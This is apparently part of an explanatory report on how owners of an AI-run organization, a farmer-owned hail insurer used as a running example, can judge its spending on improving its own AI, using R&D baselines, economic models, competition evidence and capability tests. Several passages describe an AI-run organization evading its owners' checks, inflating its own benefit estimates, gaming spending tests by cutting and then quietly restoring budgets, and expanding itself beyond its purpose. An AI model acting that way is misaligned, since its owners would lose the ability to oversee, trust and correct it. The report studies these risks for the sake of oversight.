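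Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programs and staff interviews, partly because these need no new technology. An AI-run organization has few staff to interview, so it would have to rely more on technical checks. Baker and colleagues expected it to remain possible to circumvent these checks until research made substantial progress. The recent work on sensors is part of that research, but much of it involves single chips or simulations. However, AI agents produce much more detailed logs than human employees, and these logs could partly replace interviews if they went straight to storage that the organization's own systems couldn't edit.

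### What the law requires companies to disclose

Many leading AI companies stopped publishing their pretraining compute in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. The EU AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models it covers to document the computation they used for training and give this information to regulators on request, but it doesn't require them to publish it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer can do this without revealing how much compute its internal agents use.

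An insurer that only fine-tuned another company's model would probably fall outside both requirements, so the farmers would have to write their own requirements into the insurer's rules. These would include a regular report of chip-hours by purpose, invoices sent directly by suppliers, and an auditor's right to rerun jobs.

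## Research spending across industries as a baseline

Once the farmers who own the hail insurer have a reliable figure for its spending on its own AI, they will want to know whether it is high. They can compare it with other companies' research intensity, which is R&D spending divided by sales. By that measure, the insurer spends 3.6% of its premiums on its own AI. Depending on which table the farmers use, that is either about seven times the normal level for finance or slightly above it.

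### The official ratios

The main US figures come from a survey by two federal agencies, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) and the Census Bureau. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* puts research intensity in 2023 at 5.1% for all industries, 5.5% for manufacturers and 4.8% for other companies. Total business R&D spending in 2024 was $765 billion, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a newsletter series on innovation policy.

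The table adds German figures from *Table 1.5.2* by the country's research ministry (BMFTR), and figures for listed companies from *R&D Ratios & Budgets* (2025), a commercial compilation by Schonfeld & Associates. The last column shows R&D as a share of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services). It comes from the *OECD Taxonomy of Economic Activities Based on R&D Intensity* (Galindo-Rueda and Verger, 2016), which mostly uses 2011 data. The finance figures combine banks and insurers.

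| Industry | R&D as a share of sales | Source of that ratio | R&D as a share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 25.8% | NCSES, 2023 | About 24%, for all electronics |
| Pharmaceuticals | 17.8% | NCSES, 2023 | About 28% |
| Software publishing | 14.6% | NCSES, 2023 | About 29% |
| Vehicles | 5.6% | BMFTR | About 15% |
| Finance | 0.5% | BMFTR | Under 0.5% |
| Finance and real estate | 3.3% | Schonfeld & Associates, 2024 | – |
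| Retail | 1.3% | Schonfeld & Associates, 2024 | Under 0.5%, with wholesale |

The US ratio is the R&D that companies perform in the country, whoever pays for it, divided by their domestic sales. For 2023, NCSES sampled 46,000 of about 1.16 million companies, and 71% responded. But the published ratio covers only companies that performed or funded at least $50,000 of R&D. If companies with a tenth of an industry's sales spent 5% of their sales revenue on R&D and the rest spent nothing, the published ratio would be 5%, although the industry as a whole spent 0.5%. Leaving out the other companies has little effect on the ratio for semiconductors but greatly raises it for an industry in which most companies do no research.

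The survey also leaves out companies with fewer than 10 employees. NCSES's *Annual Business Survey* (2026) covers research at businesses with one to nine employees. Neither survey would cover an AI-run organization with no employees.

The European Commission instead ranks the 2,000 companies that invest most in R&D worldwide, using their published accounts. The Commission counts research that a company pays for itself and leaves out research under contract for customers. To enter the ranking in *The 2024 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (2024), a company had to invest at least €67 million in R&D, several times the hail insurer's entire budget. In the *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard*, which uses accounts for 2024, the companies' R&D totaled €1,446.2 billion. Software companies accounted for 24.9% of it, IT hardware for 22.0%, health for 19.9% and vehicles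 for 13.6%. These are shares of total R&D, so a big industry like vehicles can rank high even if it spends a modest fraction of its sales on R&D.

The sample in Schonfeld & Associates' *2024 R&D Spending and Intensity Benchmarks* (2025) consists of more than 2,700 listed companies in 280 industries. This may partly explain why its figure for finance is so much higher than the German one, since a payments company that reports its software development as R&D would raise the average and a local savings bank would not appear. The farmers' insurer is probably more like the savings bank.

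The insurer's ratio rises from 3.6% to 13% if its sales exclude the premiums it pays back to farmers as claims. Any comparison therefore has to use the same denominator throughout, and the OECD's column can't serve as a baseline for a ratio based on sales.

National averages differ too. Carvalho (2022) finds that research intensity in the United Kingdom is relatively high in vehicles and aircraft but relatively low in pharmaceuticals and software publishing.

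Comparisons over time also need care. The Commission reports R&D growth of 6.3%, but comparing the 2024 Scoreboard's total of €1,257.7 billion for 2023 with the later edition's total gives 15%. In the US survey, some companies stopped reporting spending that didn't meet the definition of R&D. This meaningfully lowered the 2023 figures, and NCSES did not revise the earlier years.

Research spending is also growing fast enough in real terms to make a baseline out of date. *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reports that real R&D spending by an OECD panel of 60 of the world's largest R&D investors grew by 13.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. It grew by 23% in software and by 2% in life sciences, and it fell in vehicles and aerospace. If software sales grew by 10% in a year when research spending grew by 23%, research spending would rise from 14.6%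 of sales to 16.3%. An AI-run software company whose ratio rose by that much would only have kept up with its industry.

### How much companies in one industry differ

Research spending varies widely among companies in the same industry. Cohen and Klepper (1992), in *The Anatomy of Industry R&D Intensity Distributions*, found a similar pattern in many US industries: many companies do no research, most of the others cluster at a low level, and a few spend far more. A company that spends twice its industry's average may therefore be quite ordinary.

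The share of revenue that chipmakers spend on R&D varies widely. According to their annual reports, Intel spent $16.5 billion on R&D in 2024 from revenue of $53.1 billion, or 31%, and Nvidia spent $12.9 billion from revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, or 10%. Nvidia's share had been 27% two years earlier, and it fell because revenue nearly quintupled while R&D spending rose by about three quarters.

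In the US survey, research intensity fell with company size, from 11% at companies with 10 to 249 employees to 5.1% at those with 250 to 24,999 and 4.6% at the largest. This doesn't prove that a company spends a smaller fraction on research as it grows, because small companies that do research may be concentrated in research-heavy industries. But an average dominated by giant companies is still a poor baseline for a small AI-run organization.

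Young companies can spend more than 100% of their revenue on R&D, because investors fund their research long before they have much to sell. The drug developer Moderna had revenue of $60 million in 2019 and spent $496 million on R&D, a ratio of more than 800%. In 2021, when it was selling a COVID-19 vaccine, it spent about $2 billion from revenue of $18.5 billion, or 11%. By 2024, revenue had dropped to $3.2 billion and the ratio had risen to 140%. Moderna spent the money on much the same thing in all three years, developing medicines.

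The 2024 Scoreboard included 94 US companies with fewer than 250 employees. Together they spent €10.6 billion on R&D, an average of about €113 million per company and at least €450,000 per employee. That would be a large share of sales for most companies of that size.

Companies that spend far more on research than they make in sales barely affect official averages, because statisticians divide total research spending by total sales. Suppose nine companies each have sales of $1 billion and spend $50 million on research, while a tenth spends the same amount but has sales of only $5 million. The official ratio is 5.6%. The simple average of the ten ratios is 104.5%, and the median (the middle value) is 5%. The farmers should ask for the median of similar companies, averaged over several years.

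### Research on products and research on processes

Research intensity figures, however accurate, measure the wrong thing for most AI-run organizations. Most R&D statistics cover the development of products that companies sell or hope to sell, such as new drugs or cars. The self-improvement share measures what an organization spends on improving the AI that does its own work.

Economists make a similar distinction between product research, which creates or improves what a company sells, and process research, which improves how the company makes it. For a carmaker, designing a better engine is product research, and finding a faster way to weld the body is process research. At the hail insurer, developing insurance for fruit trees would be product research. Work on the model that reads photographs is mainly process research, because farmers pay to have their claims settled and never see the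 model.

Process research is the better baseline, but published statistics often combine it with product research. Development makes up 79% of US business R&D, and the US survey defines it to include work on both products and processes. Edwin Mansfield asked companies for the split in *Industrial R&D in Japan and the United States* (1988). American companies put about a third of their R&D into processes, and Japanese companies about two thirds. If the American share were still a third, American companies that do research would spend about 1.7% of their sales on process research. But Mansfield's data are four decades old, and the gap between the two countries shows that the share has no natural level.

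Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, explain why process research should take a larger share of R&D at larger companies. A company usually keeps a better process to itself, so the gain depends on how much it already produces:

gain from process research = cost saved per unit × number of units the company makes

A new product can attract new customers or be licensed to other companies, so its value depends less on the company's current size. Suppose a better claims model costs $600,000 to develop and saves $50 per claim in the year before it becomes obsolete. It would save $500,000 for an insurer with 10,000 claims and $1 million for one with 20,000, so only the larger insurer should build it. Fruit insurance might be worth $800,000 to either. The smaller insurer would then do only product research and the larger one would do both kinds,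 without either having drifted from its purpose.

Cohen and Klepper tested this with patents, since companies rarely report product and process research separately. They found that the share of process patents tends to rise with the size of the business. Patent counts probably understate process research, because a company can keep a process secret more easily than a product it sells. *Product Innovation, Process Innovation, and Size* (Fritsch and Meschede, 2001) looked at spending by German manufacturers and found support for the same tendency, although the effect was modest.

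The finding is about the share of R&D, not the share of sales. Suppose process research rises from 20% of R&D at a small company to 40% at a very large one. At the US R&D intensities of 11% and 4.6%, process research would still fall from 2.2% of sales to 1.8%. The farmers therefore shouldn't accept growth alone as a reason for a higher self-improvement share. If the insurer handles twice as many claims, it has reason to spend more dollars on its models, but not necessarily a larger percentage of its budget.

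AI may also weaken the relationship with size. Cohen and Klepper's explanation assumes that processes are hard to sell, but a developer can rent out a model to thousands of companies at once. A small organization could then justify a large investment in its own AI by planning to sell access to it. The model would then be a product, and the farmers should decide whether they want to be in the business of selling AI.

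Process research is still not an exact match for an organization's work on its own AI. A better welding method makes a car factory more productive but doesn't help it plan, negotiate or invent the next method, as a more capable general model might. In a company run by people, the nearest equivalent would also include recruiting better managers, training staff and hiring consultants, which R&D statistics generally don't count. A baseline made only from process research is therefore likely too low for an organization whose AI also manages it.

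### Which companies to compare

An AI-run organization's R&D spending should be compared with that of organizations in the business its principals commissioned it to run, such as other retailers if they asked for a shop. The right peers for an AI-run model developer are other model developers, which spend more than half of their operating costs on R&D. Any of these developers would seem to spend too much if compared with software publishers, which spend 14.6% of sales on R&D.

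Official industry codes are an unreliable guide to an organization's baseline. The US survey assigns a company to the industry in which it does most of its R&D, if the company has reported that. The OECD usually uses the activity that accounts for most of a company's output, according to notes reproduced by AllThatStats. A company that earned all its money from groceries but did all its research on AI models would be a retailer under the OECD's rule, while the US survey might place it in a software industry. Under the US rule, an organization that shifted from selling groceries to building AI could change its baseline from about 1% to about 15%, which would make its spending look normal.

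Suppose an AI-run retailer has sales of $100 million and spends $4 million on training models to forecast demand and order stock. That is 4% of sales, about three times the 1.3% that listed retailers spend on R&D. But most retailers buy their software, and the price includes the supplier's research. If a retailer spends 5% of its sales on software from publishers that put 14.6% of their own sales into R&D, it pays for research worth about 0.7% of its sales, which its own R&D figure leaves out. Adding this to the 1.3% gives a fairer baseline of 2%, so the AI-run retailer spends twice as much as its peers. If the AI-run retailer also rents models from a developer, its own figure needs the same adjustment.

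The baseline is harder to apply to drug development, because research on drugs and research on the company's own AI are both large. An AI-run drug company with $1 billion in sales could spend $178 million on R&D, the US average for its industry, and put all of it into its own AI. It would match the baseline while doing no work on any particular drug. Its principals should compare its spending on drug candidates with what other companies spend on theirs, and its spending on AI with what those companies spend on research tools, laboratory automation and software.

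Figures from a few similar insurers would be a more useful baseline for the hail insurer than any national table. The farmers could ask each insurer what it spends per claim on developing its claims software, including software it buys. Only the $900,000 for the photograph model, or $90 per claim, clearly belongs in that comparison. If an insurer buys its planning software or employs people to plan, the farmers would need to count those costs to have something to compare with the $700,000 for the planning model.

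### What a departure from the baseline can show

If the insurer spends $90 per claim and its peers spend $30, even after the farmers adjust for size, bought-in software and unusual years, the farmers have good reason to ask for an explanation. At 10,000 claims a year, roughly $600,000 is in question.

Like the share itself, the baseline doesn't show why the insurer spends more. The cause could be waste or drift, or the insurer may be halfway through a project that its peers finished last year. The statistics also cover mostly companies run by people. An organization that relies on AI for nearly all its work has more to gain from better AI than one that uses it only to sort photographs, so the farmers should expect the insurer to spend somewhat more.

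A normal figure is weak evidence of loyalty. The insurer could record training as customer service, or match its peers in total while spending the money on the wrong model. If AI systems came to run most insurers and all of them overspent on themselves, the median would also rise and each insurer would look normal. The farmers could guard against this by keeping a baseline from when people still ran most insurers and adjusting it only for changes they can check, such as the price of compute or the number of claims.

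## Economic models of the justified level and of competitive pressure

By comparing the hail insurer with its peers, the farmers can learn whether it spends an unusual amount on its own AI, but not how much it should spend. For that, they need to estimate the return on the spending. Economists have long studied similar problems, such as how much a company should spend on advertising or research. They have also studied why competing companies can spend more than is best for them as a group.

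### When training pays for itself

Suppose an organization spends 100 a year on inference, and a training run would cut that bill by 30% for 18 months, after which the new model is obsolete. The run saves 30 a year for a year and a half, so the organization can justify spending up to 45 on it:

most it can justify = yearly inference bill × fraction saved × years the saving lasts

Delays reduce this limit. If training takes six months and the model still becomes obsolete 18 months after the start, only 12 months of savings remain and the limit is 30. The limit also falls if inference would have become cheaper anyway. If prices halve every year, the same 30% cut saves only about 28 over the full 18 months.

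Often an organization has to repeat the training to keep the saving. If inference would cost 150 over 18 months without training, and training reduces that by 30%, the organization spends 105 on inference. If it also spends 45 on training every 18 months, the total is 150 again, so it saves nothing overall. Training is then 30% of the total, the same as the percentage it saves on inference. An organization that trains only to lower its inference bill therefore can't justify a training share higher than that percentage.

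The insurer spends $2 million a year on training, including engineers and data, and $4.5 million on inference. Training is 31% of the $6.5 million total, and it pays for itself only if the insurer would otherwise have spent at least that total on inference. The farmers could check this by asking an outside developer what it would charge to process the same claims with a rented model. They should count other benefits separately, such as fewer wrong payments.

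Breaking even is also a low standard. A smaller run that costs 20 might cut the original bill by 25% and save 37.5, leaving the organization 17.5 better off. Spending another 25 to reach a 30% cut would save only 7.5 more, so the larger run would just break even.

### Dividing compute between training and inference

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out which mix of training and inference reaches a given level of performance with the least compute. An organization can often replace one with the other. It can train a small model for longer, so that it matches a larger model but takes less compute to run. It can also save on training by having a model attempt each task several times and keeping the best answer, which uses more inference.

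Suppose performance depends on training compute T and inference compute I in this way:

performance = T^a × I^b

The exponents a and b measure how much each kind of compute helps. Increasing training by 1% improves performance by about a percent, and increasing inference by 1% improves it by about b percent. But 1% more training costs more if the organization already does a lot of it. The improvement per extra dollar is therefore proportional to a/T for training and b/I for inference. If a/T is larger, the organization can move a dollar from inference to training and get better performance for the same money. It has found the cheapest mix when the two are equal:

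a/T = b/I, so T/I = a/b

Training should therefore take a/(a + b) of the compute. If the exponents are equal, it should take half.

In Epoch AI's example of a bad mix, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training allows ten times less inference, the developer can get the same performance from 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101.

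The exponents differ between techniques. By Epoch AI's rough figures, training a small model for longer can use up to about 16 times more training compute and cut inference compute by a factor of about 5. If that rate held throughout, training should take about 37% of compute. Repeated attempts can replace a 1,000-fold increase in training compute with a million-fold increase in inference compute, if checking the answers takes little compute. Inference is then a poor substitute for training, so training should take about 67%. Both rates are averages over wide ranges, but the formula needs the rate at the organization's current mix of training and inference.

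Epoch AI concludes that spending on training and inference should usually be of the same order of magnitude. One would be ten times the other only if a were ten times b or the reverse, and known techniques don't suggest such a large difference.

The insurer uses 25% of its compute for training. If a and b were equal, it could get the same performance for $5.2 million instead of $6 million by using half its compute for training. An insurer that used 75% would waste the same amount. The formula can therefore be used to identify an extreme split, but not to choose between 40% and 50%. An organization could also go far above the best share before its performance per dollar fell enough for the farmers to notice.

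The best share doesn't depend on how much work the organization has. If the number of claims doubled, the insurer should spend more on both training and inference, in the same ratio as before.

The formula has limits, some of which Epoch AI points out. The organization may run out of known ways to replace inference with training, and it has to decide how much to train before it knows the demand. The formula also covers a single model and leaves out the experiments behind it, which take most of the R&D compute at the developers examined earlier. Finally, some inference, such as rollouts in reinforcement learning, is part of training and belongs in T. Ord (2025) also distinguishes this inference from inference for customers in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

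### The best ratio of research to sales

An organization may also improve its AI to attract more customers. In *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality*, Dorfman and Steiner (1954) derived a rule for how much a company should spend on advertising. The best ratio of advertising to sales is the percentage by which 1% more advertising raises sales, divided by the percentage by which a 1% higher price reduces them. Economists have since applied the rule to spending on research.

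Research keeps its value for longer than one year. Nerlove and Arrow (1962), in *Optimal Advertising Policy under Dynamic Conditions*, dealt with the same issue in advertising by treating it as an investment in a stock of goodwill that gradually wears away. Applied to research at a company whose sales grow steadily, their rule becomes:

R/S = (η/ε) × (δ + g)/(δ + r)

- R is yearly research spending and S is yearly sales.
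- η (eta) is the percentage by which sales rise if the company's stock of knowledge is 1% larger.
- ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales fall if the price is 1% higher.
- δ (delta) is the fraction of the stock that becomes obsolete each year.
- g is the yearly growth of sales, and r is the interest rate.

The first part of the formula, η/ε, is the profit from a larger stock of knowledge, relative to sales, because a company that sets its price to maximize profit keeps 1/ε of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Holding the stock costs r + δ, the rates of interest and obsolescence. The company should add to the stock until the extra profit no longer covers that cost. It then has to replace what becomes obsolete and expand the stock as fast as sales grow, which takes spending of (δ + g) times the stock.

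Suppose a 10% larger stock raises sales by 2%, so η is 0.2, and the other values are ε = 4, δ = 30% and r = 10%. The best ratio of research to sales then depends on growth:

| Yearly growth of sales | Best ratio of research to sales |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 16.25% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that fast growth can justify a ratio several times higher than a stable company's, because a growing company has to build knowledge now for later sales. This is a legitimate reason for AI developers to spend a lot on research, but it applies only while they are growing fast.

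The farmers need a different version of the formula because they want to lower the cost of handling claims, not increase sales. They can replace S with that cost, and η/ε with the percentage by which it falls when the stock of knowledge grows by 1%. The insurer spends $2 million on improvement and $8 million on handling claims, a ratio of 25%. If half its knowledge becomes obsolete each year, the interest rate is 5% and the number of claims is constant, that ratio is right only if a 10% larger stock of knowledge cuts the cost by about 2.75%. The farmers could compare this figure with how much the last few models reduced the cost of handling claims.

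If the cost of claims were growing by 20% a year because the number of claims was rising, the same calculation would justify spending $2.8 million on improvement, and the self-improvement share would be 26% instead of 20%. Once the growth stopped, the share should return to 20%, even if the insurer had become much larger. An organization that explains a high share by its growth should be able to say when it expects the share to fall.

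All of these rules assume a reliable estimate of how much the spending helps. In an AI-run organization, that estimate may come from the same AI systems that the money would be spent on. If the insurer doubled its estimate of the saving from a larger stock of knowledge, the rule would allow it twice the budget.

### Why rivals raise the total

When organizations compete to be first, each may have a good reason to spend more on improving its AI than it would without competitors. Economists model this as a patent race, in which several companies look for the same invention and only the first to find it gets the prize.

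Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled companies racing to make a discovery and assumed that each pays for its research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model so that each company keeps paying until one of them wins. In both models, more spending makes an early discovery more likely, with diminishing returns. Each company weighs its own chance of winning against its own costs, but ignores that raising this chance lowers its rivals' chances. As a result, the companies spend more than would be best for them jointly.

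A version of Lee and Wilde's model with made-up numbers shows how large the effect can be. The prize is worth 100 and the interest rate is 10%. Spending 5 a year gives a laboratory a 20% yearly rate of success, and it has to quadruple its spending to double that rate. The table shows what each laboratory spends per year until one of them succeeds.

| Number of laboratories | Each one's yearly spending in a race | Each one's yearly spending if they cooperate |
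|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 1.8 |

With two laboratories, the race brings the discovery after 1.7 years on average instead of 3.2. Each laboratory's expected gain after costs is 27.1, compared with 30.5 if they cooperate. But neither can gain by holding back alone. If one kept to 3.0 a year, its rival would do best to spend 8.7. The rival could then expect a gain of 34.0, and the laboratory that held back only 24.2. Each laboratory's principals would therefore be right to approve the higher budget, although they would all be better off if neither laboratory had it.

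Additional rivals make each company spend more in Lee and Wilde's model but less in Loury's. Companies in Loury's model have to commit their money at the start, so they spend less when rivals make them less likely to win, whereas in Lee and Wilde's they can stop spending once a rival wins. AI developers resemble both cases. Chips on a long contract are mostly a commitment made at the start, while a developer can stop paying for short-term capacity soon after a rival wins.

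The race is also only excessive from the companies' point of view. Customers benefit from an early discovery, and other companies can learn from it. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated that society's return on American companies' R&D was at least twice the companies' own. If that holds for AI, a race might bring total spending closer to what is best for society. But the estimate doesn't include the possibility of a catastrophe, which critics of the race between AI developers worry about most.

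Being first matters little in hail insurance. Two insurers can both have good models for reading photographs, and the second to develop one may lose some customers for a year but not the whole market. If the insurer's AI systems argued that they had to spend heavily to be first, the farmers should ask what the insurer would gain by being first and why a second insurer couldn't share that gain.

### Evidence on competition and innovation

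Models of patent races give every company a chance of winning, but a company that is far behind may give up. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied about 300 companies listed in Britain from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how small profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that were cited by later patents. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

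They attribute the shape to two opposing effects. When companies have similar technology, competition leaves each with little profit, so they have a strong reason to innovate and get ahead. When one company is far behind, competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it innovates less.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which people made investment decisions for imaginary companies. More competition made companies that were level with their rivals invest more, and tended to make those behind invest less. The experiment is useful because it changed competition directly, whereas in the British data innovation could also have affected profit margins.

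The upside-down U relating competition to innovation doesn't appear in every dataset. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship in American data. A principal therefore can't assume that competition raises research spending, or calculate how much it should raise it. The more reliable finding is that the effect depends on how far the organization is from its rivals.

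Competition explains high spending better at a leading AI developer than at the hail insurer. The insurer has little chance of catching up with developers whose research budgets are thousands of times larger, and it can rent their models. Training its own general model in response to their progress would be the opposite of what the theory predicts for a company far behind.

### Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals

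The clearest public example of the competitive argument is the claim, which Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's prospectus, that the company will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop". This is a paraphrase from a list of takeaways, so the filing's wording may differ.

The phrase is Anthropic's. *When AI builds itself* uses it for a possible future stage in which AI agents could build and train models themselves. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement and that doing so is not inevitable.

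Other accounts of the filing show how much of the work Claude already does, but they do not establish that competition requires it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing as saying that the company's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while boasting to prospective investors that it is a "competitive advantage". The institute campaigns against developing self-improving AI, so its summary is not neutral. But an advantage over rivals is closely related to a need to keep up with them, because in a race each company's attempt to get ahead is the reason the others give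 for their own spending.

A prospectus is also weak evidence that the competitive pressure is real. A company has to warn investors about important risks and can be sued for omitting one, so it has reason to include even unlikely ones. It also wants to sell shares, and a plan to move faster than its rivals may attract buyers. The company would have both incentives whether or not it would lose to its rivals without closing the loop.

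Even if the claim is true, whether the spending is justified still depends on who the principals are. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to consider the people its conduct materially affects as well as its shareholders' financial interests, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Losing to rivals would hurt the shareholders, but it would hurt the public only if the rivals were less careful or their products were worse.

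According to *Anthropic RSI-Warnung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Anthropic also said in its amended filing of November 2 that it doesn't expect to let Claude develop whole generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding. That would be hard to keep to if rivals moved faster by removing their own oversight. A patent race creates the same pressure, because a laboratory that holds back alone helps its rival.

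Anthropic's public position is what the race model would predict for a company that dislikes the race but can't leave it unilaterally. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that Anthropic wants AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic will pace its development only if the whole industry does. However, a company that only wanted to expand might take the same position if it thought an agreement was unlikely, because it could support a slowdown without expecting to have to slow down.

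### Telling competition from self-serving growth

An organization's stated reasons for spending more on its own AI are not enough to distinguish competitive pressure from self-serving expansion, since the systems seeking a larger budget can always point to a rival. How the spending changes is more informative.

If competition drives the spending, the spending should change when rivals act. Suppose another insurer begins to settle hail claims within an hour. The farmers would expect their own insurer to spend more on the model that reads photographs, either after the announcement or shortly before it if the insurer saw it coming. Competition would be a weaker explanation for more spending on the planning model. The timing alone can mislead, because cheaper chips could make every insurer spend more at once, and the race models differ on whether an extra rival raises or lowers each company's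 spending. A more informative test comes when the pressure eases. If the rival abandons its one-hour service and the extra spending continues, competition is no longer a good explanation.

The farmers can also observe what the insurer spends when it is sheltered from competition, for example because they have promised to stay with it for five years or its main rival has left the market. It would still have reason to fund self-improvement that pays for itself through cheaper claims, but any spending meant only to keep up with rivals should disappear. If that spending was $600,000 of the $2 million, the self-improvement share should fall from 20% to about 15%, assuming the cost of claims stays the same. The fall might take a year or more if the insurer has already committed to renting the chips.

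Human managers who are protected from outside pressure don't always expand their companies. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studied American companies after state laws protected them from hostile takeovers. Managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and built fewer new ones. Most of them seem to have wanted an easier life rather than a larger company. An AI system wouldn't necessarily share that preference. If Omohundro is right that most goals give a system reason to improve itself, it might keep investing in its own capability after the pressure ends, so the test may work better for AI-run organizations than for companies run by people.

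The farmers can also check how the training budget responds to unexpected money. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow*, argued that managers with more cash than they can invest well tend to spend it anyway. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, for example, oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration even though it earned less than their investors could have earned elsewhere. A summer with little hail would leave the insurer with extra money, but it wouldn't make better models any more useful. If the training budget rose afterwards, the farmers should suspect that the insurer was spending more because it had the cash.

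Matching peers is the weakest of these tests, because a whole industry can overspend at once. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reports that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research. Any one of them could already justify its spending by pointing to the others. A company that spent much more than its peers would at least have to explain why the same competition affected it differently.

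A coordinated slowdown would show more about why these developers invest in self-improvement than any comparison between them. A company that invests only because its rivals do should cut its spending once all of them have to cut theirs. If it looked for exceptions or moved the work outside the agreement, competition was probably not its only reason.

An AI-run organization could learn about these tests and adjust its spending to pass them. The insurer might cut its training budget for the first year of the farmers' five-year promise and then quietly restore it. Its response to events it doesn't control, such as a rival's bankruptcy, is therefore better evidence than its response to an experiment it knows about. Comparing several events also helps, because the insurer would have to disguise its response to each one.

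### When competition selects for drift

Even if the tests show that an organization had an innocent reason for its spending, the spending could still harm its principals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control over the economy and other institutions without any AI system trying to take it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, these institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Competition then rewards the institutions that rely on people least, because consulting people is slow and expensive.

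Competition can raise the average share of budget that AI-run companies spend on their own AI even if no company changes its behavior. Suppose that nine out of ten companies in a market spend 20% of their budgets on their own AI and grow by 5% a year. The tenth spends 35% and grows by 15%, because it has better models and rarely waits for its owners' approval. If all ten start at the same size, the tenth will have 63% of the market after 30 years, and the average share, weighted by company size, will have risen from 21.5% to about 29%. Each company would still spend the same share of its budget on its own AI as it did at the start, so an auditor who checked each one for drift would find none.

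Selection can also work against a company that spends more on self-improvement. If the extra 15% of the budget brought no advantage, the tenth company would have higher costs than its rivals and would probably shrink. Competition has often protected customers from wasteful companies in this way. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues applies when self-improvement makes an organization grow faster but doesn't make it serve its principals better. That is less likely while the principals can judge the service and leave. Farmers, for example, know whether the insurer paid for their flattened barley, and can switch if they are dissatisfied.

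It becomes more likely as fewer people are involved. If AI systems also ran the farms and chose the insurer, they might prefer one that exchanged data quickly with their own software, even if it was worse at paying claims. The farmers would still own both businesses, but ownership protects them only if they can understand and reverse the decisions. An insurer that had to wait for their approval might lose business to one that didn't.

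The cause of the spending therefore matters mostly for what the farmers should do. They can replace the insurer's systems if those have drifted, but if competition is responsible, a replacement would face the same rivals and soon need the same budget. The farmers would then need a limit that also applied to the other insurers. Agreements between competitors to restrict investment can break competition law, so the limit would probably have to come from a regulator or a legislature.

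## Tests of capability growth as an alternative to counting money

The farmers who own the hail insurer could test how much more capable its AI has become instead of auditing its budget. The two measures can give very different results. If the insurer spends $1 million on a training run that fails, its self-improvement share goes up but its AI gets no better. A cheap fine-tuning run can make the AI much more capable while adding little to that share.

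Tests can also work when outsiders can't see the accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how it divided its research compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR still estimated that the pace of AI research and development at the company had doubled as of October 2026, probably mainly because of automation, with a wide range from a 30% speedup to a tripling.

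### Cheap changes that match large training runs

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected early evidence that small amounts of spending can have large effects. They studied techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. To compare the techniques, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain":

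1. Measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure its performance with the technique added.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the same performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means a technique helps as much as using five times the training compute. Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

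| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training compute) | Inference cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
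| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and math text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on math tests | About 10% | 1 |

Suppose the insurer's base model cost $50 million to train, and the insurer spends $50,000, or 0.1% of that, teaching it to use tools. This is 0.5% of the insurer's $10 million budget, but on some tasks it could improve the model as much as $1 billion of pretraining would.

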